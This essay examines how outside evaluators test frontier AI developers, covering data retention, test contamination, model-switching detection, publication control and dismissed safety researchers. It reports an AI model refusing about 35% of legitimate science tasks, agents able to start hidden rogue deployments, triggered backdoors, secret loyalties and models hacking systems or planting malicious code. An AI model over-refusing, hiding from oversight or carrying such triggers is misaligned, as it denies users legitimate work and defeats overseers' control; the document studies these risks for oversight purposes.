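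Random samples are much worse at finding a single serious incident. If one record in 100,000 describes it, a team that reads 3,000 has a 3% chance of finding it. The sample also has to come from a complete list, and at OpenAI the investigators had to return twice before they were satisfied with how the company had assembled the data. AI agents can read far more than six people can, but the investigators at OpenAI found them unreliable. A model that reviews its own developer's records may also share the faults it is meant to detect.

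An employee who knows about the incident can point the evaluators to it. Anthropic's encouragement for staff to share information is therefore worth more than several extra evaluators, provided they feel free to report bad news. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, since an employee may say less if a manager can find out who talked to the evaluators.

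## What the developer sees of the evaluators' work

An evaluator's interview with an employee is private only if the developer cannot later find out who took part or what was said. If the evaluator books the meeting in the developer's calendar and types up the answers on one of its laptops, a manager may be able to read both. Remote work also leaves records, because every query sent over an API passes through the developer's servers.

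Visibility covers who at the developer can read an evaluator's queries, outputs, notes and conversations, when they can read them, and how they may use what they learn. A filter that scans each query for signs of misuse and stores nothing gives the developer little advantage. If the team releasing the model can read the same queries a week before the evaluator reports, it can prepare a rebuttal or a quick fix.

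### What each arrangement exposes

By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse. It keeps them longer if required by law or if needed to protect its services or other people. Since March 2023, it has not trained models on API data unless the customer agreed.

Some customers get zero data retention, a contractual promise that the developer will not store their inputs and outputs. OpenAI has to approve each customer, and the promise doesn't cover every service. Fine-tuning jobs and batches of queries stay on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes them, so an evaluator who fine-tunes a model through the public API leaves more data with OpenAI than one who only sends prompts.

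OpenAI can also withdraw the promise for a particular customer and model, after written notice, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read whatever its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities routinely ask about pathogens and hacking, so the classifiers will probably flag more of their work than most customers'.

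In June 2026, Anthropic made 30-day data retention compulsory for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5. The rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had negotiated, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it.

Both companies have since designed systems in which the customer holds the logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of records stored in the customer's own cloud account, with warnings sent directly to the customer. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026 and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a version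 in which OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert but not the text behind it. A run of severe biology alerts from a known evaluator's account would still show OpenAI what the evaluator was testing.

A company can see more of on-site evaluators' work because it controls their computers. It can record the documents they open, the searches they type and the drafts they save. A minder in the room can also overhear them discussing a result before they have decided what it means. The table compares what a company could technically see under each arrangement. What it actually reads depends on its policies and the contract.

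| Arrangement | Queries and outputs | Notes and drafts | Conversations among evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Readable in logs, usually for 30 days | Hidden | Hidden |
| API with zero retention | Pass through the developer's servers, which should not store them | Hidden | Hidden |
| API with customer-held logs | Open to automated monitoring; the developer may receive alerts | Hidden | Hidden |
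| Company laptop and network | Readable for as long as the company keeps records | Readable if written on the laptop | Readable if sent over company systems |
| Room with a minder | Visible on the screen | Visible on the screen or on paper | Audible |
| Secure enclave | Hidden, apart from agreed results | Hidden | Hidden |

### Training on the test

If a developer trains a model on an evaluator's questions, the model may later answer them from memory. On a mathematics test, that makes the model look more able than it is. On a safety test, the developer would be tempted to train the model to refuse those particular questions or behave well in those scenarios, which could leave the underlying fault in place. A developer could also train on the questions by accident if logs of the evaluation got into a large training dataset that nobody had checked.

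The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, organises its tests around this risk. Its ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system handles unfamiliar puzzles, so they lose their value if the system has seen the puzzles before. The foundation publishes some tasks for anyone to practise on and withholds the rest. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on that year's competition, describes two withheld sets of 120 tasks each for ARC-AGI-2:

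- **Semi-private.** The foundation uses these tasks to test commercial models, which means sending them to the developers' APIs.
- **Private.** These tasks decide the foundation's prize competition. Only a few trusted parties can see them, and the report calls the set "theoretically free from leakage".

The ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, describes the middle set of tasks as only "semi-private" because the tasks go to outside companies and some may leak over time. The foundation requires zero data retention from every provider it tests. It also switches off web search, since a model that searched for help could put a task on the web. It releases a new version of the test about once a year.

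A commenter on the LessWrong post *Francois Chollet inadvertently limits his claim on ARC-AGI* thought that people with access to the logs at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind could probably find the semi-private tasks, but did not claim that anyone had looked. An API query contains the question but not the answer, so the company would still have to solve the tasks. This would take little effort for ARC-AGI puzzles, because ordinary people can solve them.

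The foundation watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, models normally do better on the public tasks, which are easier. If the semi-private score rises to match the public one, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This method can only detect large leaks. For a model that solves half of 120 tasks, the score's standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. If ten tasks leaked and the model would have solved five of them anyway, its score would rise by about 4 points, which is within the noise. The gap also narrows without a leak as models approach full marks on both sets. On ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder, so a leak of semi-private tasks would widen the gap.

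The foundation relies heavily on zero retention. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions under its June rule. The foundation said it would publish results if it could run the test without handing over the questions.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for 300 of them and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

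Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, for which OpenAI reported a record score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. Most had believed only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

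The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement. Epoch replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and cited the held-out set as a way to verify models' abilities independently. bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform* that this set did not yet exist, and Epoch later confirmed that it was still being finalised.

OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3, and no public evidence contradicts this. But it had the means to train on the test, and the public did not know that. Other developers didn't have the solutions, which also made it harder to compare OpenAI's models fairly with theirs.

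A held-out set of 50 problems would reveal heavy training on the other 250, but could miss a moderate amount. Suppose a model can solve 30% of the problems on its own, and training on the solutions raises its score on the 250 to 40%. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 7 points, so Epoch would need a gap of about 14 points to be 95% confident that it was real. This assumes that both sets are equally difficult. OpenAI can also read the held-out questions, so it could solve them itself or train its models on similar ones.

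### Recognising the evaluator's account

Evaluators usually work through accounts that the developer set up for them, so the developer knows who they are. The developer often gives these accounts special treatment to make testing possible. METR mentions models with "special settings enabled for METR", and OpenAI raised the rate limits of the investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack. Special treatment would be harmful if the developer secretly used it to improve the result, such as by applying stricter filters to the evaluator's account or using more computing time for each answer. No public case of this is known, but it would be easy to do and hard to detect from outside.

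Testers had a related problem when they ran Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks because it wrongly flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. The service then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through a task. The switch appeared in a separate log but not in the answer, and the testers had to separate the tasks Fable 5 completed alone from those Opus 4.8 helped with. The topic triggered the switch, so this is not evidence that Anthropic treated evaluators differently, but it does suggest that an evaluator who reads only the answers could miss a switch aimed at its account.

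### Learning what the evaluator suspects

A developer that sees an evaluator's queries can often guess the conclusion before the report is written. If it sees fifty attempts to make a model sabotage code, for example, it knows what the evaluator is worried about. It could then fix only that behaviour, prepare its public response or decide what to withhold.

Developers learn of findings early, usually because evaluators tell them. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI private reports before publishing anything, and OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own account. Sharing early also helped the investigators, because OpenAI gave them fuller transcripts after they complained about gaps in the data.

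OpenAI's early view of the report affected what the public could read, and not only through redactions. METR reports that OpenAI's feedback led the investigators to edit the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI asked for these changes after the investigators had written up their findings. A company that can read drafts as evaluators write them could respond before they have reached any conclusions.

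### Why developers want to watch

An evaluator may hold a login to a model without safeguards, and that login could be as useful to an attacker as it is to the evaluator. Anthropic argues that automated checks on single queries can't catch the most sophisticated misuse, because attackers spread it over many sessions and accounts. A company has to keep the data for some time to connect those sessions and accounts.

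The second reason is theft. The thief who stole METR's key asked an AI agent on the exposed server to reveal it. When METR noticed the unusual traffic, it told the company whose models the key gave access to. Hurel and colleagues list both stolen credentials and access that persists after it should have ended among the main security risks of outside testing. A developer can watch for either without reading the evaluators' questions, by checking how much an account is used, when, and from where.

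Developers also worry about tests that get out of control, as when Meta's model broke into another company during a test by Irregular. A developer that monitors the model's commands as it runs can stop such an attack, while reading the logs a month later only helps to explain it. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed an incident in which models tried to plant malicious code in open-source software. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* quotes reactions to that incident.

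These are good reasons for automated monitoring and for letting a few security staff investigate alerts, but not for giving the same data to the people who train the model or decide on its release. A company could separate the two groups, much as METR separates its embedded team from the rest of its staff, but an outside evaluator would find it hard to check that the company had done so.

### Company staff beside embedded evaluators

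In October 2026, Reuters reported, citing an anonymous source, that AI companies and evaluators were discussing whether company employees should observe embedded teams as they work. They were also discussing whether to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures are meant to prevent leaks of trade secrets.

Observers could stop an evaluator from photographing a page or copying a file, but not from remembering an idea and repeating it to a rival. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once addresses that risk more directly, although an evaluator could still change companies later. This restriction also prevents the same people from comparing two companies and shrinks an already small pool of specialists.

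The observer would see what the evaluators were starting to suspect. Evaluators might avoid a line of inquiry that would annoy their hosts, or wait until they were alone to discuss it. Employees would have more reason to keep quiet, because an observer in an interview would know who said what. Nobody has measured how much observation changes evaluators' work, but evaluators already feel some pressure. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access and "know that it comes at a cost". METR admitted to a similar pressure when it wrote the Hugging Face report.

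OpenAI had already used escorts for the METR and Redwood Research staff who tested its monitoring in the summer. An escort who takes visitors through secure areas is less intrusive than an employee who watches their screens. If a company insists on observers, it could choose them from its security staff, forbid them to report anything except a suspected leak, and keep them out of interviews. Similarly, the court order for source code review in Northern California lets the code's owner watch the visiting experts only to prevent copying.

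### Which remedies work

The remedies address different harms, and some of them depend entirely on the developer's honesty.

| Remedy | Training on the test | Special treatment of the account | Early knowledge of suspicions | Can the evaluator verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to retain data | Reduces it | No effect | Reduces it | Not without auditing the developer |
| Held-out questions | Prevents it until their first use | No effect | Hides those questions until their first use | Partly, by comparing scores |
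| Decoy queries | Little effect | No effect | Reduces it | No |
| Anonymous accounts | No effect | Reduces it for public models | Hides who is asking | Partly, by comparing accounts |
| Secure enclaves | Prevents it if the protection holds | Reduces it if the enclave runs the public model | Hides the queries | Largely, by attestation |
| Logs held by a third party | Reduces it | No effect | Reduces it | Only for the third party's copy |

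An evaluator can't verify a developer's promise not to retain queries, because the developer's servers have to process each query before deleting it and could make a copy that the evaluator can't see. The promise is still worth having because it makes accidental training on the queries less likely and gives the evaluator a contract to enforce. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which appears in *AI Act Documents*, also promise not to store or analyse inputs or outputs from external tests without the evaluators' express permission.

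**Held-out questions** work best when the developer has never seen them. But an evaluator has to send a question over the API to use it, which makes the question semi-private at best. ARC Prize can keep its private set secret because it does not send those tasks to commercial APIs, so it cannot use the set to test closed models in the ordinary way. An evaluator could write new questions for every test, but good questions take a long time to write.

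**Decoy queries** hide the real questions among irrelevant ones. With nine decoys for every real question, an observer who can't tell them apart has a one-in-ten chance of picking a real one. The evaluator also pays about ten times as much. ARC Prize caps a test run at $10,000, so a run at that limit would cost about $100,000 with decoys. The decoys also have to resemble the real questions, because an observer could easily spot a question about nerve agents among nine about cooking.

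Decoys can also help detect whether a developer has trained on the evaluator's logs. An evaluator could put 20 invented facts in its prompts, each with an answer chosen at random from ten options, and ask a later model about them. A model that had never seen them would guess about two correctly. Its chance of guessing ten or more is less than one in 100,000, so a score that high would be strong evidence that the developer had trained on the logs. A low score would prove little, since the developer might have filtered out the invented facts or the model might not have memorised them.

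Anonymous accounts are the most direct way to check whether an evaluator gets special treatment. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 comparable prompts from its own account and 1,000 from an account that the developer doesn't recognise. If the model refuses 8% from the first and 5% from the second, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With only 100 prompts from each account, the same percentages would be almost no evidence of different treatment. The evaluator should avoid sending identical prompts from both accounts, because the developer may then connect them. This check works only for models that the public can use, since a developer has good reason to know who is using an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

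Enclaves can hide the questions from the developer and prove which model answered them, if the evaluator can check the software and trusts the hardware. The developer could still prepare a different model for the enclave, so the evaluator also needs evidence that ordinary customers get the model the enclave runs.

**Logs held by a third party** could satisfy both the developer and the evaluator better than logs held by the developer. An outside custodian could keep the logs encrypted and open them only if there were signs of theft or misuse. The evaluator could check who had opened the custodian's copy, but not whether the developer had made its own copy while processing the queries. Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems store the logs with the customer instead, which protects confidentiality but can leave the customer to investigate alerts about its own account. That is a weakness if a thief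 has broken into the evaluator's systems, so for models without safeguards the custodian should receive the alerts too.

These remedies do little for an embedded evaluator who types everything into a company laptop. A separate computer for notes and drafts would help more, provided it stayed in the building and only the evaluators could decrypt its disk. The evaluators could then write down a suspicion without the company seeing it, and the company could still inspect any files they wanted to take out.

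## What the developer decides about an evaluation

A developer can give outsiders deep access and still shape what they find, because it usually chooses the evaluators, the model they test and the employees they may question. Brundage and colleagues warned in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. On-site access does not end this influence, and it gives the developer a few more decisions to make.

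### Who makes each decision

The table shows who normally makes each decision where no law requires the developer to grant access.

| Decision | Remote access | On-site access |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Developer for unreleased models; anyone with an account for public ones | Developer, often down to each member of the team |
| Which model version | Developer; for public models, the evaluator picks from those on sale | Developer, though the evaluator can ask for others |
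| When, and for how long | Developer before release; evaluator afterwards | Both, by agreement |
| Scope | Evaluator, within what the interface allows | Both, by agreement; the developer rules on later requests |
| What staff may say | Developer | Developer |
| What the evaluator publishes | Evaluator for public models; the contract decides for unreleased ones | The contract decides, usually with a right for the developer to redact |
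| Whether access continues | Developer | Developer |

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four groups on-site access. One of them is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the pilot. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It says its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's.

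Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI limits them to agreed claims, models and periods, and selects the employees they may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee not on the approved list approaches the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages, a restriction that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained about in a story carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI answered that assessors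 can ask to speak to people outside the list and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

The restriction on unlisted employees does the most damage, because the company learns of the conversation before it starts.

The scope of an evaluation can matter more than its depth. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even excellent work on all four could therefore leave that question unanswered.

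A tight schedule can also lead evaluators to underestimate a model's capabilities. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 and thought more effort to draw out the models' abilities would have raised their scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety.

### The Llama 4 version on LMArena

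A test result helps the public only if it describes the model people use. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The entry, which Meta had tuned for conversation, took second place, but it was not the version Meta released for download. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

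Meta's launch material mentioned an "experimental" chat version, but LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Outsiders could measure the difference between this version and the released one because Meta had published the released version's weights. If a developer submitted a customised version of a closed model, LMArena could test the public version only through the developer's API.

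Developers can also gain by choosing the best of many honest results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the true value by luck. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring the developer to name the version before testing starts, or by publishing the score of every version it tested.

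### Checkpoints that change after the test

Evaluators often test a model before the developer has finished it. OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, and training may continue after the tests end. The released model can differ greatly from the one tested. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of o3 that scored 75.7% on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 53% at its medium setting. The scores are not directly comparable because the two models used different amounts of computing per puzzle, but OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the preview.

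In that case, the public got a weaker model than the one the evaluators tested. The opposite change is more worrying for safety, because late training could add a capability or a harmful behavior after the evaluators have finished testing.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company's staff may use a model for months before its release, and a misaligned model could do harm in that time. Evaluators therefore need to test checkpoints from throughout training, then briefly repeat the main tests on the final version. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, so that the conclusions lapse when the model changes.

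### Statistical tests for a switched model

An evaluator can check over an API whether the public service still runs the model it tested. Suppose the tested model solved half of a set of tasks, and the evaluator wants to know whether the developer has replaced it with one that solves 47%. The check can fail in two ways: a false alarm, when the model has not changed, and a miss, when it has. To keep false alarms to 5% and misses to 20%, the number of attempts needed on each version is about

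(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.47 × 0.53) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350.

Few evaluators could afford that many attempts at long tasks. Comparing the text of short answers costs less, because each answer carries much more information than a pass or a fail. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a way to do this in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the service and several from a trusted copy of the model. If both sources run the same model, two answers from different sources should resemble each other about as much as two answers from the same source. A statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy measures any difference between the two sets of answers.

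With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the best simple version of the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across changes such as compressing or fine-tuning the model. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them gave different answers from Meta's published weights. If all 31 had used those weights unchanged, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged only one or two. The differences do not prove dishonesty, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money.

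Testing repeatedly catches more changes but raises more false alarms. An evaluator who tests a service every day with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Cutting the daily rate to 0.1% reduces this chance to 3%, but the test then misses more real changes unless the evaluator sends more prompts.

With a closed model, the evaluator has no trusted copy to compare with the public service. The evaluator can instead compare the service's answers with those saved during the evaluation, provided that it tested the model with the same system prompt, filters and settings that customers get. Answers from a version without safeguards would differ from the public service's even if the weights were identical.

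A developer that wants to deceive the evaluator can make the substitution much harder to detect by switching only some of the queries. If the service sends one query in ten to the other model, the gap of 3 percentage points shrinks to 0.3. The required number of attempts grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it rises a hundredfold, to about 435,000. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found similar limits when text-only tests were tried against compressed models and random switching. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many providers do not share them. The developer could also recognise the evaluator's account and send its queries only to the tested model, which is a reason to repeat the check from an anonymous account.

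No test of this kind would expose a model that behaves normally until it receives a secret phrase. The methods work well against a provider that cuts costs but poorly against someone inside the developer who has carefully prepared a second model.

### What presence and attestation settle

An evaluator on the premises can hash the weights file it tested and compare the result with the hashes of the files on the servers that handle customer requests. But if the developer's staff choose the servers and type the commands, the evaluator sees only what they decide to display. The check is much stronger if the evaluator picks servers at random and runs its own software on them. If 5% of the servers held a different model, checking 60 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

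If the public service ran in secure enclaves, attestation could give evaluators and customers the same assurance remotely, as long as the hardware is sound and the approved program does not pass queries to another server.

Neither method reveals a model that the developer keeps off the list, but a search of the company's computing records might. At the sizes assumed earlier, one copy of a model with a trillion weights needs at least 13 chips. If the company has 100,000 chips, that is 0.013% of the total, which ordinary gaps in the records would conceal. A thousand copies would need 13,000 chips, or 13%, and would be hard to hide from anyone who could compare the records with the electricity bill. Evaluators with access to computing records could therefore detect large-scale use of a secret model, but probably not a single copy used by a few people.

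### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how decisions about publication worked in a fairly generous arrangement. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, and answered questions about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing.

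METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public text, although some earlier contracts had included that right. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. This conclusion is unflattering to developers, so the process evidently allowed unwelcome findings.

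Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, before approving the release of its information. The report names four companies, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth took part and left when it saw its private report. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims were redacted without any note in the text.

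METR also said that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, although an insurer or a regulator would want to know which company monitors its agents worst. METR said it held back partly because it needs good relationships with companies, but it stood by its conclusions. Disclosing these choices makes the report more trustworthy, but because of them, the absence of criticism of a particular company is very weak evidence in that company's favour.

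An earlier review handled redactions better. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the full and public versions of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to sabotage its work. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what it had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced secrecy fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions justified. Anthropic had also marked each one in place, so readers could see where text was missing. When METR said that some redacted material about differences between models was important, Anthropic added a general description of it.

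That review also shows how private comments change what the public reads. METR's earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Anthropic had fixed several problems, which is a good result, but people who read only the published version would underestimate how many faults the first draft had.

### The bargaining of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI then endorsed "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have shifted.

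Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said it did not accurately reflect all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval of whole reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

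These replies are consistent with much of what the sources alleged. Anthropic confirmed that it can approve some reports, and a right to redact confidential information can amount to control if the company decides what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing such information without the company's consent. A week after the talks appeared to shift, Anthropic announced the arrangement under which it cannot veto METR's conclusions. Pressure from evaluators therefore seems to have had some effect. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter demanding independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

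Under OpenAI's November agreements, Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

Apollo may not publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement. (OpenAI calls this statement an "attestation", but it is unrelated to hardware attestation.) The rule is reasonable because one employee may be wrong about what the company does. But it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined. OpenAI can redact evidence for confidentiality but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

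*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish. A delay is sensible when the finding is a prompt that defeats a safeguard, because publication would help attackers. Publishing a finding that managers ignored a warning would not help attackers, so a delay would mainly give the company time to prepare its reply.

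### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel safe telling them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information, including in work involving an external organisation that evaluates models (AFP, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, worked on safety. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

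Korbak said OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him but gave no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

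OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said that the decisions "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", that it does not fire people for raising concerns, and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. Financial Express reproduced the statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

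The public evidence does not show who is right. The researchers had criticised AI development openly for weeks, and in September Korbak wrote that he was glad OpenAI allowed him to say he was unhappy with much of what it did. That fits OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism. But OpenAI has not said what information the three shared or with whom, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was or whether other employees would have lost their jobs for it.

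Whatever the answer, OpenAI employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs after work that involved outside evaluators, and they don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong. So the safest response for them is to tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the individuals by publishing a precise list of what staff may share with an approved evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

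### The argument for access that leaders cannot shape

Some of the danger may come from the developer, although most discussion of access treats the developer as a careful owner and the evaluator as a possible source of leaks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, because AI systems could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation such a group now needs. The systems might also have secret loyalties, having been trained to serve a particular person while appearing neutral. This is a forecast about more capable systems, and nobody has documented a case. It is still reasonable to plan for, since the leaders of an AI company would have access to its strongest models before any customer and before most of their own staff.

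Strong security tends to make such misuse harder to notice. The measures that stop a spy, such as dividing secrets among small groups and restricting who may enter, reduce the number of honest employees who could see that something was wrong. A developer could counter this by including outsiders in each restricted group, and security would suffer little if they followed the same rules as everyone else.

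If a company's leaders decide whom to admit and what to show, an honest evaluator can reach a false conclusion. They could present a clean model while using another, and no current method would reliably reveal a single hidden copy. They could also share records that are genuine but irrelevant. For example, an evaluator who studies only the company's largest training run would miss a small later fine-tuning run that gave a model a secret loyalty. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible and that the best current practice reaches the lowest.

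From these points, advocates of stronger oversight conclude that access which leaders cannot shape is worth some added risk of leaks. That step needs a comparison of harms. Let p be the yearly chance that leaders seriously misuse a model, d the share of such cases that the access would prevent, and H the harm in each case. Let q be the added yearly chance of a serious leak and L the harm from one. The access is worth having if

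p × d × H > q × L.

Suppose 1,000 employees already have comparable access and the yearly chance that one of them causes a serious leak is 5%. Six equally trustworthy evaluators would raise that chance by about 0.03 percentage points. If a leak and misuse by leaders were equally harmful, and the evaluators' access prevented 30% of such misuse, the access would be worth granting whenever the yearly chance of misuse exceeded 0.1%. All these figures are assumptions, and nobody has a good estimate of the chance of misuse. Still, the calculation shows that a few well-vetted people can be worth admitting even if misuse by leaders is unlikely.

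A developer can reasonably keep some decisions about an evaluation. If it cannot choose which model evaluators test, which records they sample or whether they return next month, it has lost its main means of arranging a favorable result. Letting it redact its training methods restores little of that power, as long as the evaluators have seen those methods and can say whether the redactions affect their conclusions.

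### Thieves, captured evaluators and dependent guests

The strongest practical objection to evaluators whom the company cannot refuse is that one of them may steal from it. A foreign intelligence service would want to place someone in a job with guaranteed access to several laboratories. If such evaluators were ten times as likely to leak as employees, the six in the example would add 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a leak, and the chance of misuse would have to exceed 1% a year to justify admitting them. Somebody therefore has to vet them. The company could raise security objections to a particular person, as OpenAI can with Transluce's staff, and an outside body could decide whether each objection was genuine. The company could also monitor evaluators for copying, as it does employees.

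Evaluators can also become too friendly with the company, or too reliant on its money, to criticise it. The public letter from evaluators opposes admitting embedded evaluators who have other significant business with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Brundage and colleagues say people should wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. An evaluator compromised in this way does more harm than having no evaluator, because its approval reassures people who would otherwise have stayed suspicious.

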